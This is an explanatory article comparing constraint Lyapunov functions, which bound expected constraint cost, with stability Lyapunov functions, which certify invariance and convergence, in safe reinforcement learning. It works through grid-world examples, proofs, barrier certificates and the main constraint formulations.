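# Two meanings of "Lyapunov function" in safe reinforcement learning: bounding constraint cost and certifying stability

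## What is a Lyapunov function, and why does safe reinforcement learning have two kinds?

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a system so that the number falls as the system runs. It is named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who used such functions in the 1890s to show, without solving differential equations, that their solutions settle down. Control engineers later applied the method to robots, aircraft and chemical plants. Since about 2000, researchers have also used it in safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that tries to keep a program that learns by trial and error from doing damage while it learns and afterwards.

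In safe reinforcement learning, "Lyapunov function" refers to two different objects. A *constraint Lyapunov function* bounds the expected total of some unwanted cost, such as the number of times a robot collides with something. A *stability Lyapunov function* proves that the robot stays within a region and converges to a target. They look similar because both are functions of the state that decrease. But bounding the expected number of collisions does not by itself determine where the robot ends up, and neither does proving convergence determine how many collisions happen on the way.

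### States, policies and costs

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system is in some *state*, and the learning program, called the agent, picks an action. The agent then incurs a cost, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent looks for a policy with a low expected total cost.

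In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) tested their algorithms on a small example in which a robot crosses a 25-by-25 grid with 625 states. The robot moves one cell at a time, and with probability 0.05 noise sends it to a random neighbouring cell instead. Each move carries a fuel penalty of 1, and reaching the destination earns a reward of 1,000. Some cells contain obstacles, which the robot can pass through but should avoid.

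A designer could add a penalty for collisions to the fuel cost, but would then have to decide how much fuel a collision is worth. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) instead has a separate constraint cost d(x) for being in state x, and a budget d₀, which is the largest expected total constraint cost the designer allows from the start state x₀. On the grid, d is 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere, and d₀ is usually 5. The *constraint value function* D of a policy gives the expected total constraint cost from each state, so a policy meets the budget when D(x₀) ≤ d₀.

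The total cost over an endless run can be infinite. Chow and colleagues avoid this with a finite *horizon*, assuming that every run reaches a terminal state within a fixed number of steps, at most 200 on the grid. The other common method is a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a cost once for each step before it occurs. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100, and a collision a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a collision now. A discounted budget therefore limits a weighted count of collisions, in which late ones count for little.

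### A check on one step, a conclusion about the whole run

Computing D directly requires averaging over every run that a policy might produce, and checking whether a pendulum comes to rest by observation would require watching it forever. A Lyapunov function replaces either task with a condition on a single step.

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a ball rolling on a flat surface. Friction continually drains its kinetic energy, so it will stop, even if nobody can work out where or when. Their simplest theorem applies the same reasoning to a function that is positive everywhere outside a target set. If every step from outside the set either enters it or lowers the function by at least some fixed amount, the system must eventually enter the set. For example, if the function starts at 10 and the fixed amount is 0.5, 20 steps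 without entering the set would bring the function to 0 or below. The function is positive everywhere outside the set, so the system must enter it within 20 steps.

This argument holds whichever actions the agent chose, as long as each one lowered the function. This makes the technique attractive for a learning agent, whose policy changes with every update. In each state, the agent can choose any action that meets the one-step condition, without the new proof that a condition on whole runs would require after every update.

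The table compares the two versions, with x′ for the state that follows x. The left column gives Chow and colleagues' definition. The right column gives the discrete-time stability theorem as stated in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), for a system with suitably continuous dynamics and no random noise.

| | Constraint Lyapunov function L | Stability Lyapunov function V |
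|---|---|---|
| Values | L = 0 once the run has ended, L ≥ 0 before that | V = 0 at the target, V > 0 everywhere else |
| Condition on one step, in symbols | L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x′)] in every state before the end | V(x′) < V(x) in every state with V(x) ≤ c, except the target |
| The same in words | The value here covers the cost of being here plus the value expected at the next step | Every step leads to a strictly lower value |
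| Conclusion about the run | The expected total constraint cost from x is at most L(x), so the policy meets the budget if L(x₀) ≤ d₀ | A run that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c and converges to the target |

(E stands for the expected value under the policy. With discounting, γ multiplies E[L(x′)].)

L can be thought of as the robot's remaining allowance for constraint cost. If the robot is on an obstacle where L = 3, it incurs a cost of 1, so the expected value of L at its next cell can be at most 2. An empty cell adds no cost, so L can stay the same for any number of steps while the robot moves through empty cells. V, by contrast, must fall at every step until the system reaches the target.

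The values of L and V also mean different things. L is measured in units of cost, so if the cost counts collisions, L(x₀) = 4.2 means that the expected number of collisions starting from x₀ is at most 4.2. Multiplying L by ten gives a bound that is still valid but ten times looser, and it may exceed the budget. The scale of V doesn't matter, because the proof covers the same states and reaches the same conclusion if V and c are both multiplied by ten. The condition on L applies to the average over a step's possible outcomes, so a good outcome can make up for a bad one.

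### Five terms that go with these functions

A *level set* of V is the set of states at which V is at most some number c. If V is the squared distance from a target in the plane, its level sets are discs around the target. A set is *forward invariant* if no trajectory that starts in it leaves. Under the condition in the right column, the level set for c is forward invariant, because leaving it would require V to rise. A *region of attraction* is a forward-invariant set from which every trajectory also converges to the target. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can always recover to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane.

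A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value, such as a gambler's money in a game that favours the house. In the left column, the constraint cost accumulated so far plus the value of L in the present state is a supermartingale. This sum starts at L(x₀) and never rises on average, so L(x₀) bounds the expected total constraint cost.

A *barrier function* certifies that a system stays out of an unsafe set, but not that it converges. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) uses the example of a pole balanced on a moving cart. Let h be the squared angle of the pole minus the square of the largest permitted angle, so that h is zero or negative while the pole is within the limit. One discrete-time condition is h(x′) ≤ (1 − η)h(x), where x′ is the state that follows x and η is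 some number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1 and h = −1, the next value can be at most −0.9, so the pole may move towards the limit but cannot pass it. The pole may also swing back and forth inside the limit forever without settling.

### Where the two uses come from

Research on the stability meaning starts with Lyapunov's "second method", which involves finding a function whose derivative is negative along the trajectories of a differential equation. Kalman and Bertram (1960), in *Control System Analysis and Design Via the "Second Method" of Lyapunov*, presented it to control engineers as the most general approach then available to the stability of dynamic systems. The second part of their paper extended the method to systems that move in discrete time steps, the form needed for reinforcement learning.

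Forty years later, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, proposed combining reinforcement learning with Lyapunov-based control for problems where an agent must reach a target at minimum cost. In the 2002 paper, Perkins and Barto let an agent switch among controllers that an engineer had designed so that every pattern of switching was safe. They treated the agent as a black box. The properties they set out to prove all concern where the system goes: that it stays in a set, reaches it, reaches it and stays, keeps returning to it, or converges to it. They also covered noisy systems, where the Lyapunov function cannot be required to decrease at every step. If the function has an upper bound and each step has at least some fixed chance of lowering it enough, the system still reaches the target with probability 1, though there is no guaranteed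 time limit.

Perkins and Barto's method required an engineer to already know a suitable Lyapunov function and suitable controllers. Berkenkamp and colleagues also took the function as given in their theory, but they learned a statistical model of the partly unknown dynamics. They used level sets of V to keep exploration inside a region of attraction that grew as they collected data.

The Lyapunov functions that bound cost came to reinforcement learning through probability theory. A noisy system hardly ever settles at a point, so "stability" has to mean something else there. Meyn and Tweedie (1992) note in *Stability of Markovian Processes I* that writers on dynamical systems usually mean convergence to a fixed point, while for Markov chains (random processes whose next state depends only on the present one) the word covers a range of behaviours, such as returning again and again to the same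 part of the state space. The tests for these behaviours are *drift conditions*, which require the expected value of some function, still called a Lyapunov function, to fall from one step to the next, at least outside a central set.

Glynn and Zeevi (2008), in *Bounding Stationary Expectations of Markov Processes*, use drift conditions to compute bounds on the cost that a process accumulates, for instance in a queue. If a non-negative function falls in expectation at each step by at least the cost minus a constant c, then the long-run average cost is at most c. They note that earlier work had used the same inequalities mainly to establish stability. The two lines of work therefore have a common origin, and Perkins and Barto also refer to Meyn and Tweedie's work on Markovian systems.

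Chow and colleagues cite both traditions in one paragraph. They introduce a Lyapunov function as a measure of the energy that a system continually dissipates, citing control textbooks, Perkins and Barto, and Berkenkamp and colleagues. They then add, citing Glynn and Zeevi, that such functions can also represent the steady-state performance of a Markov process. The energy interpretation is better known, but their own function, L, belongs with the performance bounds. It only limits the cost accumulated before a run ends. They assume that each run ends within the horizon and do not use L to prove it.

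Chow and colleagues also state that no earlier work had used Lyapunov approaches to model the constraints of a CMDP explicitly. Read narrowly, this claim can stand, but two older ideas come close. The first is the "uniform Lyapunov function" from the theory of CMDPs. *On the continuity of the projection mapping from strategic measures to occupation measures in absorbing Markov decision processes* (2023) defines it as a function with values of 1 or more that meets certain conditions. Its existence guarantees that the process, from any initial state, reaches an absorbing state and stays there. This is a third meaning of "Lyapunov function", and Chow and colleagues assume the absorption it guarantees. The second is a similar idea without the Lyapunov name. Chow and colleagues report that Gábor and Kalmár used a supermartingale bound on constraint cost in 1998 that covered all policies at once.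 They found such bounds too conservative and instead build L around a single *baseline policy* already known to meet the budget.

### Two senses of "safe"

The two lines of work define safety differently. Chow and colleagues call a policy safe if it satisfies the cumulative cost constraints of the CMDP, meaning that its expected constraint cost from the start state is within budget. Berkenkamp and colleagues define failure as leaving the region of attraction. They treat safety as a property of states under a given policy, so the same policy can be safe from one state and unsafe from another.

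A designer chooses the budget, whereas the region of attraction follows from the dynamics and the policy, and the learner does not know it at the outset. The definitions also treat a single bad run differently. Suppose the grid robot hits 3 obstacles in each of nine runs and 20 in a tenth. If those runs are typical, the average is 4.7, so with a budget of 5 the policy is safe in the cost sense. In the stability sense, a single exit from the region is a failure. Kushwaha and Biron state more generally that a constraint on expected cumulative cost is weaker than a constraint that must hold at every step, and does not by itself guarantee forward invariance.

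The region of attraction does not include a budget. A car that swerves and brakes but returns to the middle of the lane has stayed safe in Berkenkamp and colleagues' sense, regardless of fuel use, tire wear or passenger discomfort.

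## What does a constraint Lyapunov function guarantee about accumulated cost?

If a policy passes the one-step check for a constraint Lyapunov function L, its accumulated cost from a given start state stays within the budget on average. The proof is short. A suitable L is easy to find when a safe policy is already available, but it is hard to find one that leaves the agent enough freedom to improve. Most of Chow and colleagues' method deals with the second problem.

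### The definition and the proof

Chow and colleagues define L relative to a baseline policy. L must never be negative, must be zero once the run has ended, and before that must satisfy L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x′)] when the baseline policy picks the action. They also require L(x₀) ≤ d₀, so L's starting value cannot exceed the budget. The proof applies the one-step condition repeatedly.

Take any policy that satisfies this condition in every state, and write x₁, x₂ and so on for the states that follow x. At x, the condition gives

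L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[L(x₁)].

The same condition holds at x₁, whichever state that turns out to be. So L(x₁) is at least d(x₁) plus the expected value of L(x₂), and substituting this gives

L(x) ≥ d(x) + E[d(x₁)] + E[L(x₂)].

After n substitutions, the right-hand side contains the expected cost of the first n steps and one leftover term:

L(x) ≥ E[d(x) + d(x₁) + … + d(xₙ₋₁)] + E[L(xₙ)].

Under the assumption that every run ends within the horizon, L(xₙ) is 0 once n reaches that limit, and the sum is then the total constraint cost of the run. Therefore L(x) ≥ D(x) in every state, and at the start state D(x₀) ≤ L(x₀) ≤ d₀. (The inequality would hold even if runs never ended, because L(xₙ) is never negative and can be dropped. The method needs the assumption elsewhere, for example to keep the expected number of steps finite.)

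This argument does not depend on the baseline policy. Once L is fixed, any other policy also meets the budget if its own actions pass the same one-step check in every state it might reach. Every such state matters because the substitution cannot continue past one where the inequality fails.

### A safe policy supplies its own L

For any baseline policy that meets the budget, the policy's own constraint value function D satisfies all the conditions on L. The expected total cost from x is the cost of being in x plus the expected total from the next state, so D(x) = d(x) + E[D(x′)]. D is never negative, it is zero after the end of the run, and D(x₀) ≤ d₀ because the policy meets the budget.

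Any policy that meets the budget therefore has a constraint Lyapunov function, and D is the smallest one. Unlike in the stability case, the function doesn't have to be hand-crafted, which Chow and colleagues describe as a major drawback of the earlier Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning. But L provides no independent evidence of safety, because a policy has a constraint Lyapunov function only if it meets the budget.

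The method still needs a safe policy to start from, and Chow and colleagues suggest the one with the lowest expected constraint cost. Finding it is an ordinary problem without constraints, since the agent can ignore fuel. If even this policy exceeds the budget, no policy meets it.

Using D itself as L can prevent a new policy from using any of the budget that the baseline policy leaves unused. Suppose a robot starts at a junction where a long corridor leads to the goal through three empty cells and a short one leads there through a single obstacle. The budget is 0.5 collisions per run, and the baseline policy always takes the long corridor. D is then 0 at the junction and in the empty cells, and 1 on the obstacle. A policy that takes the short corridor with probability p passes the check at the junction only if 0 ≥ p × 1, so p must be 0 and the robot cannot use any of its budget.

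### Spreading the unused budget

Chow and colleagues solve this by inventing an *auxiliary cost* ε(x) ≥ 0 for being in each state x. They define L(x) as the expected total of d + ε under the baseline policy. The baseline policy then passes the check in each state with a slack of exactly ε(x), which a different policy can use.

The auxiliary cost must not push L(x₀) above the budget. Let N(x) be the expected number of times that a baseline run from x₀ visits state x. The limit is then

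Σ N(x) ε(x) ≤ d₀ − D(x₀),

where the sum runs over all states before the end. The right-hand side is the part of the budget that the baseline policy leaves unused. Subject to this limit, Chow and colleagues choose ε to maximise the sum of ε(x) over all states. This is a *linear program*, meaning that both the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are linear. They reason that a larger ε allows more policies, and they hope that an optimal one will be among them.

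The exact solution of the linear program puts all of ε in the state that the baseline policy visits least often, because a unit of ε uses the least budget there. In that state ε = (d₀ − D(x₀)) / N(x), and in every other state ε is 0. It is not obvious that this helps, because the baseline policy has no slack in the other states, and a higher ε in the rarely visited state also raises L there, which makes the state harder to enter. In the junction example, the baseline policy never visits the obstacle, so N is 0 there and the linear program has no finite solution.

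Chow and colleagues also give the solution when ε must be the same in every state:

ε = (d₀ − D(x₀)) / E[T*],

where T* is the number of steps until the run ends under the baseline policy. If the expected number of steps is expensive to compute, they replace it with the maximum number, which gives a smaller ε and keeps L within the budget. They use the constant form in the versions of their algorithms that estimate these quantities with neural networks.

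At the junction, a baseline run takes 4 steps, so ε = 0.5 / 4 = 0.125. L is now 0.5 at the junction, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 in the three empty cells, and 1.125 on the obstacle. A policy that takes the short corridor with probability p passes the check if

0.5 ≥ 0.375(1 − p) + 1.125p,

which means p ≤ 1/6. The robot may now take the short corridor in one run out of six. Its expected number of collisions is 1/6, still well below the budget of 0.5.

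### Safe policy iteration

The remaining budget can be spread again, with the new policy as the baseline. Chow and colleagues call this procedure *safe policy iteration*. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute D, ε and L for the current policy.
2. Compute the expected ordinary cost, such as fuel, from each state under the current policy.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities with the lowest expected ordinary cost among those that pass the check with L. The resulting policy is the baseline for the next round.

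With the constant ε, the probability of taking the short corridor at the junction rises from 0 to 0.167, 0.278, 0.352 and 0.401 in the first four rounds and continues towards 0.5. At 0.5 the robot uses the whole budget, which is the best it can do. Every policy on the way is within budget.

Chow and colleagues prove that, in general, if the current policy meets the budget, so does the next one. The current policy's own D qualifies, so a suitable L exists. The current policy passes the check with that L, so step 3 always has at least one option. Whatever step 3 chooses also passes the check, so the new policy meets the budget by the substitution argument. By induction, every policy in the sequence is safe if the first one is. They also prove that the expected ordinary cost never rises in any state from one round to the next. Both results assume that the algorithm knows the transition probabilities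 exactly.

Chow and colleagues' guarantee of reaching the best policy is much weaker. They prove that a suitable ε leaves an optimal policy among the allowed ones if the baseline policy is close enough to an optimal policy. The safety result does not depend on this condition. Closeness is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any set of actions in a state. With a budget of 5, at most 200 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, the distance can be no more than 5 / (2 × 200²), or about 0.00006, even for a baseline policy that never touches an obstacle. Two deterministic policies that choose different actions in even one state are at a distance of 1, so the theorem has little practical use on a problem of this size. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that safe policy iteration is not guaranteed to find an optimal policy,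 and they use experiments to show that it often comes close.

### The grid-world experiment

Chow and colleagues ran the main test on the 25-by-25 grid with 5% movement noise, a budget of 5 and at most 200 steps. The robot started in one corner, and they placed the goal at random along the opposite edge. They filled 30% of the grid with obstacles in the standard setting and varied this density from 0 to 50% for the comparison. They averaged each result over 20 trials. Every method was given the transition probabilities and started from the policy with the lowest constraint cost.

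They compared safe policy iteration, and a related method called safe value iteration, with four alternatives:

- The *Lagrangian method* adds the constraint cost to the ordinary cost, multiplied by a weight that the algorithm adjusts until the policy meets the budget. Policies along the way may exceed it.
- The *step-wise surrogate* replaces the total budget with a limit on each step. From every state, the expected cost at the next step may be at most d₀ divided by the maximum number of steps.
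- The *supermartingale surrogate* is the older bound by Gábor and Kalmár. For each action, it counts the expected constraint cost as at least d₀, so savings after one action cannot make up for overspending after another.
- The *dual linear program* finds an optimal policy by solving for the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state.

Safe policy iteration stayed within budget and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration also stayed within budget and was close to optimal when there were few obstacles, but numerical instability hurt its performance as the density rose. The Lagrangian method came close to optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget as obstacles became more common.

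The surrogate methods were safe but hardly improved on the policy they started from. The step-wise version is so restrictive because its limit is 5 / 200 = 0.025, which means the chance of landing on an obstacle at the next step can't exceed 2.5% in any state. A deliberate move onto an obstacle succeeds at least 95% of the time, so the limit almost entirely rules out such moves, even though the budget would allow five per run. L allows the robot to use the budget where doing so saves the most fuel.

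The dual linear program gives the best possible policy, but it is slow because it handles all states and actions in one problem. On a larger, 60-by-60 grid, it took more than 9,500 seconds. The two safe methods instead solve a small linear program in each state, and one pass over all states took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 passes, or about 1,500 seconds, and safe value iteration needed about 200 passes, or 5,000 seconds.

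These results support the theory on one type of problem with known dynamics. They measure only the average total cost, which is what L bounds. Chow and colleagues describe the robot's goal as reaching the destination while passing through obstacles at most d₀ times. Their constraint limits only the average across runs, so a single run can exceed d₀, and they do not report how many runs went over 5.

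### What a budget of 5 allows

Suppose that the robot touches no obstacle in 39 out of 40 runs and spends all 200 steps of the remaining run on obstacles. The average is 200 / 40 = 5 steps per run, so the policy meets the budget exactly, and its own D is a valid constraint Lyapunov function. This may be acceptable if an obstacle represents a wall that the robot scrapes, but it clearly isn't if an obstacle represents a person.

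*Markov's inequality* gives the most that anyone can conclude about single runs from the average alone. For a total that is never negative, the probability that it reaches some number a is at most its expected value divided by a. With a budget of 5, this gives:

- at most 1 run in 40 with 200 collisions
- at most 1 run in 10 with 50 or more
- at most 1 run in 2 with 10 or more
- at most 5 runs in 6 with 6 or more.

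Tightening any of these limits requires further information. The policy with one disastrous run in 40 reaches the first limit. A policy that hits 6 obstacles in five of every six runs and none in the other reaches the last. Its average is 5, so it is safe in Chow and colleagues' sense, although most of its runs exceed the budgeted number.

The guarantee also applies to only one start state. L(x) bounds the expected cost from every state x, but only L(x₀) has to be within the budget. In the junction example, L is 1.125 on the obstacle and the budget is 0.5. A robot that starts on the obstacle goes over budget in every run, and no condition on L rules this out. Chow and colleagues note that their results extend to random start states. The budget then limits the expected cost averaged over start states as well, so low-cost starts can offset high-cost ones.

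The policy also does not become more cautious after early collisions, because L and the policy depend on the robot's current cell, not on how it got there. A robot that has already hit 20 obstacles acts the same way as one that has hit none if they are in the same cell.

Finally, L does not guarantee that the robot reaches the goal. Chow and colleagues assume that runs end because most reinforcement learning algorithms cut them off after a set time. A robot that circles through empty cells until step 200 has a constraint cost of 0, and L = 0 along its whole path satisfies every condition. The reward of 1,000 encourages the agent to reach the goal, but it is part of the ordinary objective, which L does not cover.

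### From expected cost to the probability of entering a hazard

A different choice of cost gives a stronger guarantee. In an appendix, Chow and colleagues show how to limit the probability that the robot ever enters a hazardous region. They add to the state a flag that starts at 1 and changes to 0 on the step after the robot first enters a hazard. The new constraint cost is the flag multiplied by the old cost, which is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere. The first step in a hazard therefore has a cost of 1, and every later step has a cost of 0.

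The total cost of a run is now 1 if the robot ever enters a hazard and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost is the probability of entering a hazard before the run ends. The budget d₀, which the designer sets between 0 and 1, limits that probability. With d₀ = 0.01, a policy that passes the check has at most a 1% chance of entering a hazard during a run.

The conditions on L also take a simpler form. After the first entry nothing more can be charged, so L can be 0 from then on. Let B(x) be the value of L while the flag is still 1. The conditions are then:

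- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state, and B(x) = 0 once the run has ended
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every hazardous state
- B(x) ≥ E[B(x′)] in every other state before the end
- B(x₀) ≤ d₀.

Control engineers call a function of this kind a *stochastic barrier certificate*. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) uses such functions to prove an upper bound on the probability that a system reaches an unsafe set. It covers systems that move continuously and hybrid ones, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. The paper appeared eleven years before that of Chow and colleagues. Its method verifies a given system, whereas reinforcement learning uses the function to choose a policy.

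The argument is the same in both cases. Prajna's *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005) uses supermartingales as barrier certificates and derives the bound from an inequality that extends Markov's from a single moment to a whole run. If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at m, the probability that it ever reaches a is at most m/a. B starts at d₀ or below and is at least 1 in every hazard, so the robot enters a hazard with probability at most d₀. Prajna turned to probabilities because a system with random disturbances usually fails a worst-case safety analysis.

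Prajna also describes barrier certificates for safety as analogous to Lyapunov functions for stability, so the two terms remain distinct. An L built on the reachability cost belongs with the barrier certificates under that terminology.

The certificate B bounds the risk from every state, not only from x₀. *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* defines a state as *p-safe* if the process starting there hits the unsafe set with probability less than p, and it lists barrier certificates as one of several ways to compute this. Since B(x) bounds that probability, every state with B(x) < p is p-safe. *Safety of stochastic systems* (Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2021) treats the start states that fail such a test as the hazards a risk assessment has to identify. A designer who doesn't know where the robot will start can use B this way, but the single number L(x₀) would not help.

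The flag isn't strictly necessary. A run that enters a hazard spends at least one step there, so the expected number of steps in hazards is at least the probability of entering one. Chow and colleagues point out that a policy that keeps the expected number of steps within d₀ therefore keeps the probability within d₀ too. With d₀ = 5 this guarantee is trivial, since no probability exceeds 1. With d₀ = 0.01 it is meaningful, but the limit is often stricter than necessary. If the robot typically spends 20 steps in a hazard once it has entered, a limit of 0.01 on the expected number of steps allows an entry in only one run in 2,000, compared with one in 100 when the flag is used.

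### Expected, chance and every-step constraints

The budget on expected total cost is one of several ways to state a safety requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven and works out how they relate. Some differ only in details, such as whether the limit can change over time, so the table groups them into five. It applies each of the five to two policies that both average 5 collisions per 200-step run. Policy A spends every step on obstacles in one run out of 40 and hits nothing in the others. Policy B hits exactly 5 obstacles in every run.

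| Kind of constraint | Example of a limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | The average total is at most 5 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Expected cost at each step | At each step, at most 2.5% of runs are on an obstacle | Meets it | Meets it only if the collisions are spread evenly over the 200 steps |
| Chance constraint | At most 5% of runs ever touch an obstacle | Meets it | Breaks it |
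| Total in every run | No run has a total above 5 | Breaks it | Meets it |
| Every step | No run ever touches an obstacle | Breaks it | Breaks it |

A constraint Lyapunov function guarantees the condition in the first row when the cost is collisions, and the one in the third row when it is the reachability cost. A policy that meets the last row's condition meets all the others, but the rows in between have no fixed order of strictness. Policy A meets the chance constraint but violates the per-run limit, while policy B does the opposite. Which policy is safer depends on whether the harm comes from the first collision or the two-hundredth.

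Wachi and colleagues explain that chance constraints are hard to handle directly, so researchers often replace them with a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. This replacement also makes the flag unnecessary. The survey calls it a *conservative approximation*, meaning that every policy that meets the limit also meets the original constraint, but a policy can meet the original constraint without meeting the limit.

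They also show how to turn a limit on each run's total cost into a limit on each step. The agent tracks its remaining budget, starting at 5 and subtracting 1 for each collision, and it must never incur a cost greater than what is left. A robot with no budget left may not touch another obstacle, however well other runs have gone. The remaining budget resembles the allowance that L represents, but unlike L, it depends on the costs the run has already incurred.

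Wachi and colleagues apply the same conversion to the expected total and conclude that limiting the expected cost at each step is the more general formulation. But the limit at each step is then the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. A designer therefore cannot set the limits before knowing the policy, which makes the conversion less useful.

The survey also separates methods by when they are safe. Methods that limit total cost usually aim to be safe once learning has finished, while those that limit cost at every step usually aim to be safe during learning as well. Safe policy iteration is an exception, since every policy it produces is within budget. But each policy is within budget only on average, so a single training run can go far over the budget of 5. Stricter constraints prevent this, but Wachi and colleagues note that a guarantee for every run usually lowers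 the reward that the agent can earn.

L can also bound the cost of every run if its one-step condition holds for every possible next state, not only on average. This requires L(x) ≥ d(x) + L(x′) for each x′ that might follow x. The same substitution, without the expected values, then shows that no run costs more than L(x₀). If neither the system nor the policy is random, the two versions of the condition are identical. On the noisy grid, the version for every next state is much stricter, because any move might push the robot onto a neighbouring obstacle. L(x₀) would have to be at least the cost of the worst possible run, and with many obstacles there may be no policy that keeps that cost within a budget of 5.

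## What does a stability Lyapunov function guarantee about where the system goes?

If V falls at every step throughout a level set, a run that starts in that set stays in it and converges to the target. These two conclusions have separate proofs, and one can hold without the other when the condition on V is weaker or the system is noisy.

### The theorem and its two proofs

Suppose the policy is fixed and there is no noise, so the next state is a function f of the current one, x′ = f(x). The target is a state the system stays in once it gets there. Besides the conditions on V in the earlier table, the proof requires f and V to be continuous and the level set for c to be closed and bounded.

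A run could leave the level set only if V rose, so forward invariance requires only that V never rises. This half of the theorem doesn't use continuity.

The run also converges to the target. The values V(x₀), V(x₁), V(x₂), … keep falling but cannot go below 0, so they approach some number v. Suppose that v is positive. The run then stays forever among the states with v ≤ V(x) ≤ c. This set is closed and bounded and excludes the target, so the drop V(x) − V(f(x)), which is continuous and positive on the set, has a smallest value m > 0 there. Every step lowers V by at least m, so after more than (c − v)/m steps V is below v, which contradicts the choice of v. Therefore v = 0, and since V is 0 only at the target, the run converges to it.

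If the dynamics f are not continuous, V can decrease at every step without approaching its minimum. Suppose a system on the number line halves the distance to 1 when x is above 1, and halves x otherwise. With V(x) = |x|, every step lowers V. But a run from 2 goes through 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and approaches 1 instead of the target at 0. The decreases in V can shrink to zero along this run because f has a jump at 1. For this reason, theorems that do not assume continuity, such as Perkins and Barto's theorem about reaching a target set, require V to fall by at least some fixed amount at each step.

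The system x′ = x − x³ with V(x) = |x| meets all the conditions for c = 1.4. A run from 1.4 goes to −1.344, then 1.084, then −0.189, and V falls each time. The level set can't be much larger, because a run from √2 (about 1.414) alternates between √2 and −√2 forever, and a run from 1.5 goes to −1.875, then 4.7, then −100. The theorem covers only runs that start in the level set. Others may converge, cycle or diverge.

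The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes. In the same system, the drop at x = 0.1 is only 0.001, and getting from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 4,950 steps. A designer who needs convergence by a deadline needs a stronger condition, such as V losing at least 10% of its value at every step.

### What weaker conditions give

If V never increases but can stay constant, the invariance proof still works but the convergence proof fails. For example, a point that moves 10 degrees around a circle at each step keeps V constant if V is its squared distance from the centre. The point stays within any disc around the centre it starts in, but it never gets closer to the centre.

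A system can sometimes converge to the target even if V is only guaranteed never to rise. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) quotes a theorem that LaSalle published in 1961 for systems that move continuously. It applies when V never rises during a run and its value grows without limit as states get farther from the target. Every run then converges to a set within the states where V is momentarily level, namely the largest one that the system never leaves once inside. For example, the energy of a weight bouncing on a spring with friction is level whenever the weight's speed is zero, which happens at both ends of each swing. But the spring immediately pulls the weight away from there, so its speed can stay zero only at the rest position, and every run converges to that position.

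In other cases, V falls only while the system is far from the target. Suppose that V drops by at least 0.1 whenever it is above 1, and that a step from a state with V ≤ 1 can raise it to at most 1.5. Any run then reaches V ≤ 1 within a number of steps that depends on where it starts, and after that V never exceeds 1.5. Control engineers call this *uniform ultimate boundedness*. The system enters a bounded region within a finite time and stays there, but it may keep moving around inside the region forever.

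### With noise, "never leaves" becomes a probability

A disturbance can raise V even under a good policy, so the usual condition for noisy systems is on the expected value of V at the next state. Harold Kushner extended Lyapunov functions to such systems in the 1960s. If E[V(x′)] ≤ V(x) in every state, V is a supermartingale along the run, and the probability that it ever reaches a level λ is at most V(x₀)/λ. Prajna used the same inequality for barrier certificates.

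To see why, we can freeze each run when V first reaches λ. Freezing doesn't raise the expected value of V, so after any number of steps it is still at most V(x₀). By then, a fraction P of the runs have frozen with V at λ or above, and V is at least 0 in the rest, so the expected value is at least λP. Therefore P ≤ V(x₀)/λ. This bound holds for any number of steps, so it also holds for an endless run. The argument uses the condition on V only in states where V is below λ.

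If V(x₀) = 1, the probability that V ever reaches λ = 20 is at most 5%. This is a strong guarantee because small risks per step usually add up. A 0.1% chance of failure at each step, for example, becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 steps. But the bound weakens for higher starting values, rising to 50% from V = 10 and to 100% from V = 20, where it guarantees nothing. It cannot be tightened without more information, because a system that jumps from V = 1 to V = 20 with probability 5%, and to 0 otherwise, meets the condition and reaches the bound exactly.

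Like a barrier certificate, a supermartingale V does not guarantee that the system will reach any particular state or region, because V satisfies the supermartingale condition even if its expected value stays constant.

### What convergence with probability 1 needs in addition

Noise can also make V rise in expectation at the target itself. Take x′ = 0.9x + w, where w is a random disturbance between −0.05 and 0.05 that is most often near 0, and let V(x) = x². The expected next value of V is 0.81x² plus about 0.0004, the average of w². At x = 0, V is 0 but its expected next value is about 0.0004, so V cannot be a supermartingale there. The system never settles at 0, because the next disturbance pushes it away again.

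Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, therefore replace the target point with a target set. "Almost-sure" convergence to this set means convergence with probability 1. They prove it under these conditions:

- no disturbance can push the system out of the target set once it is inside
- the state space is closed and bounded, and the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in their input changes their output by at most a fixed multiple
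- V is continuous and never negative
- in every state outside the target set, the expected next value of V is at least ε below its present value, for some fixed ε > 0.

This kind of V is called a *ranking supermartingale*, a term from research on whether programs with random steps terminate. It doesn't have to be zero on the target set, a condition that Lechner and colleagues note is hard to impose on a neural network.

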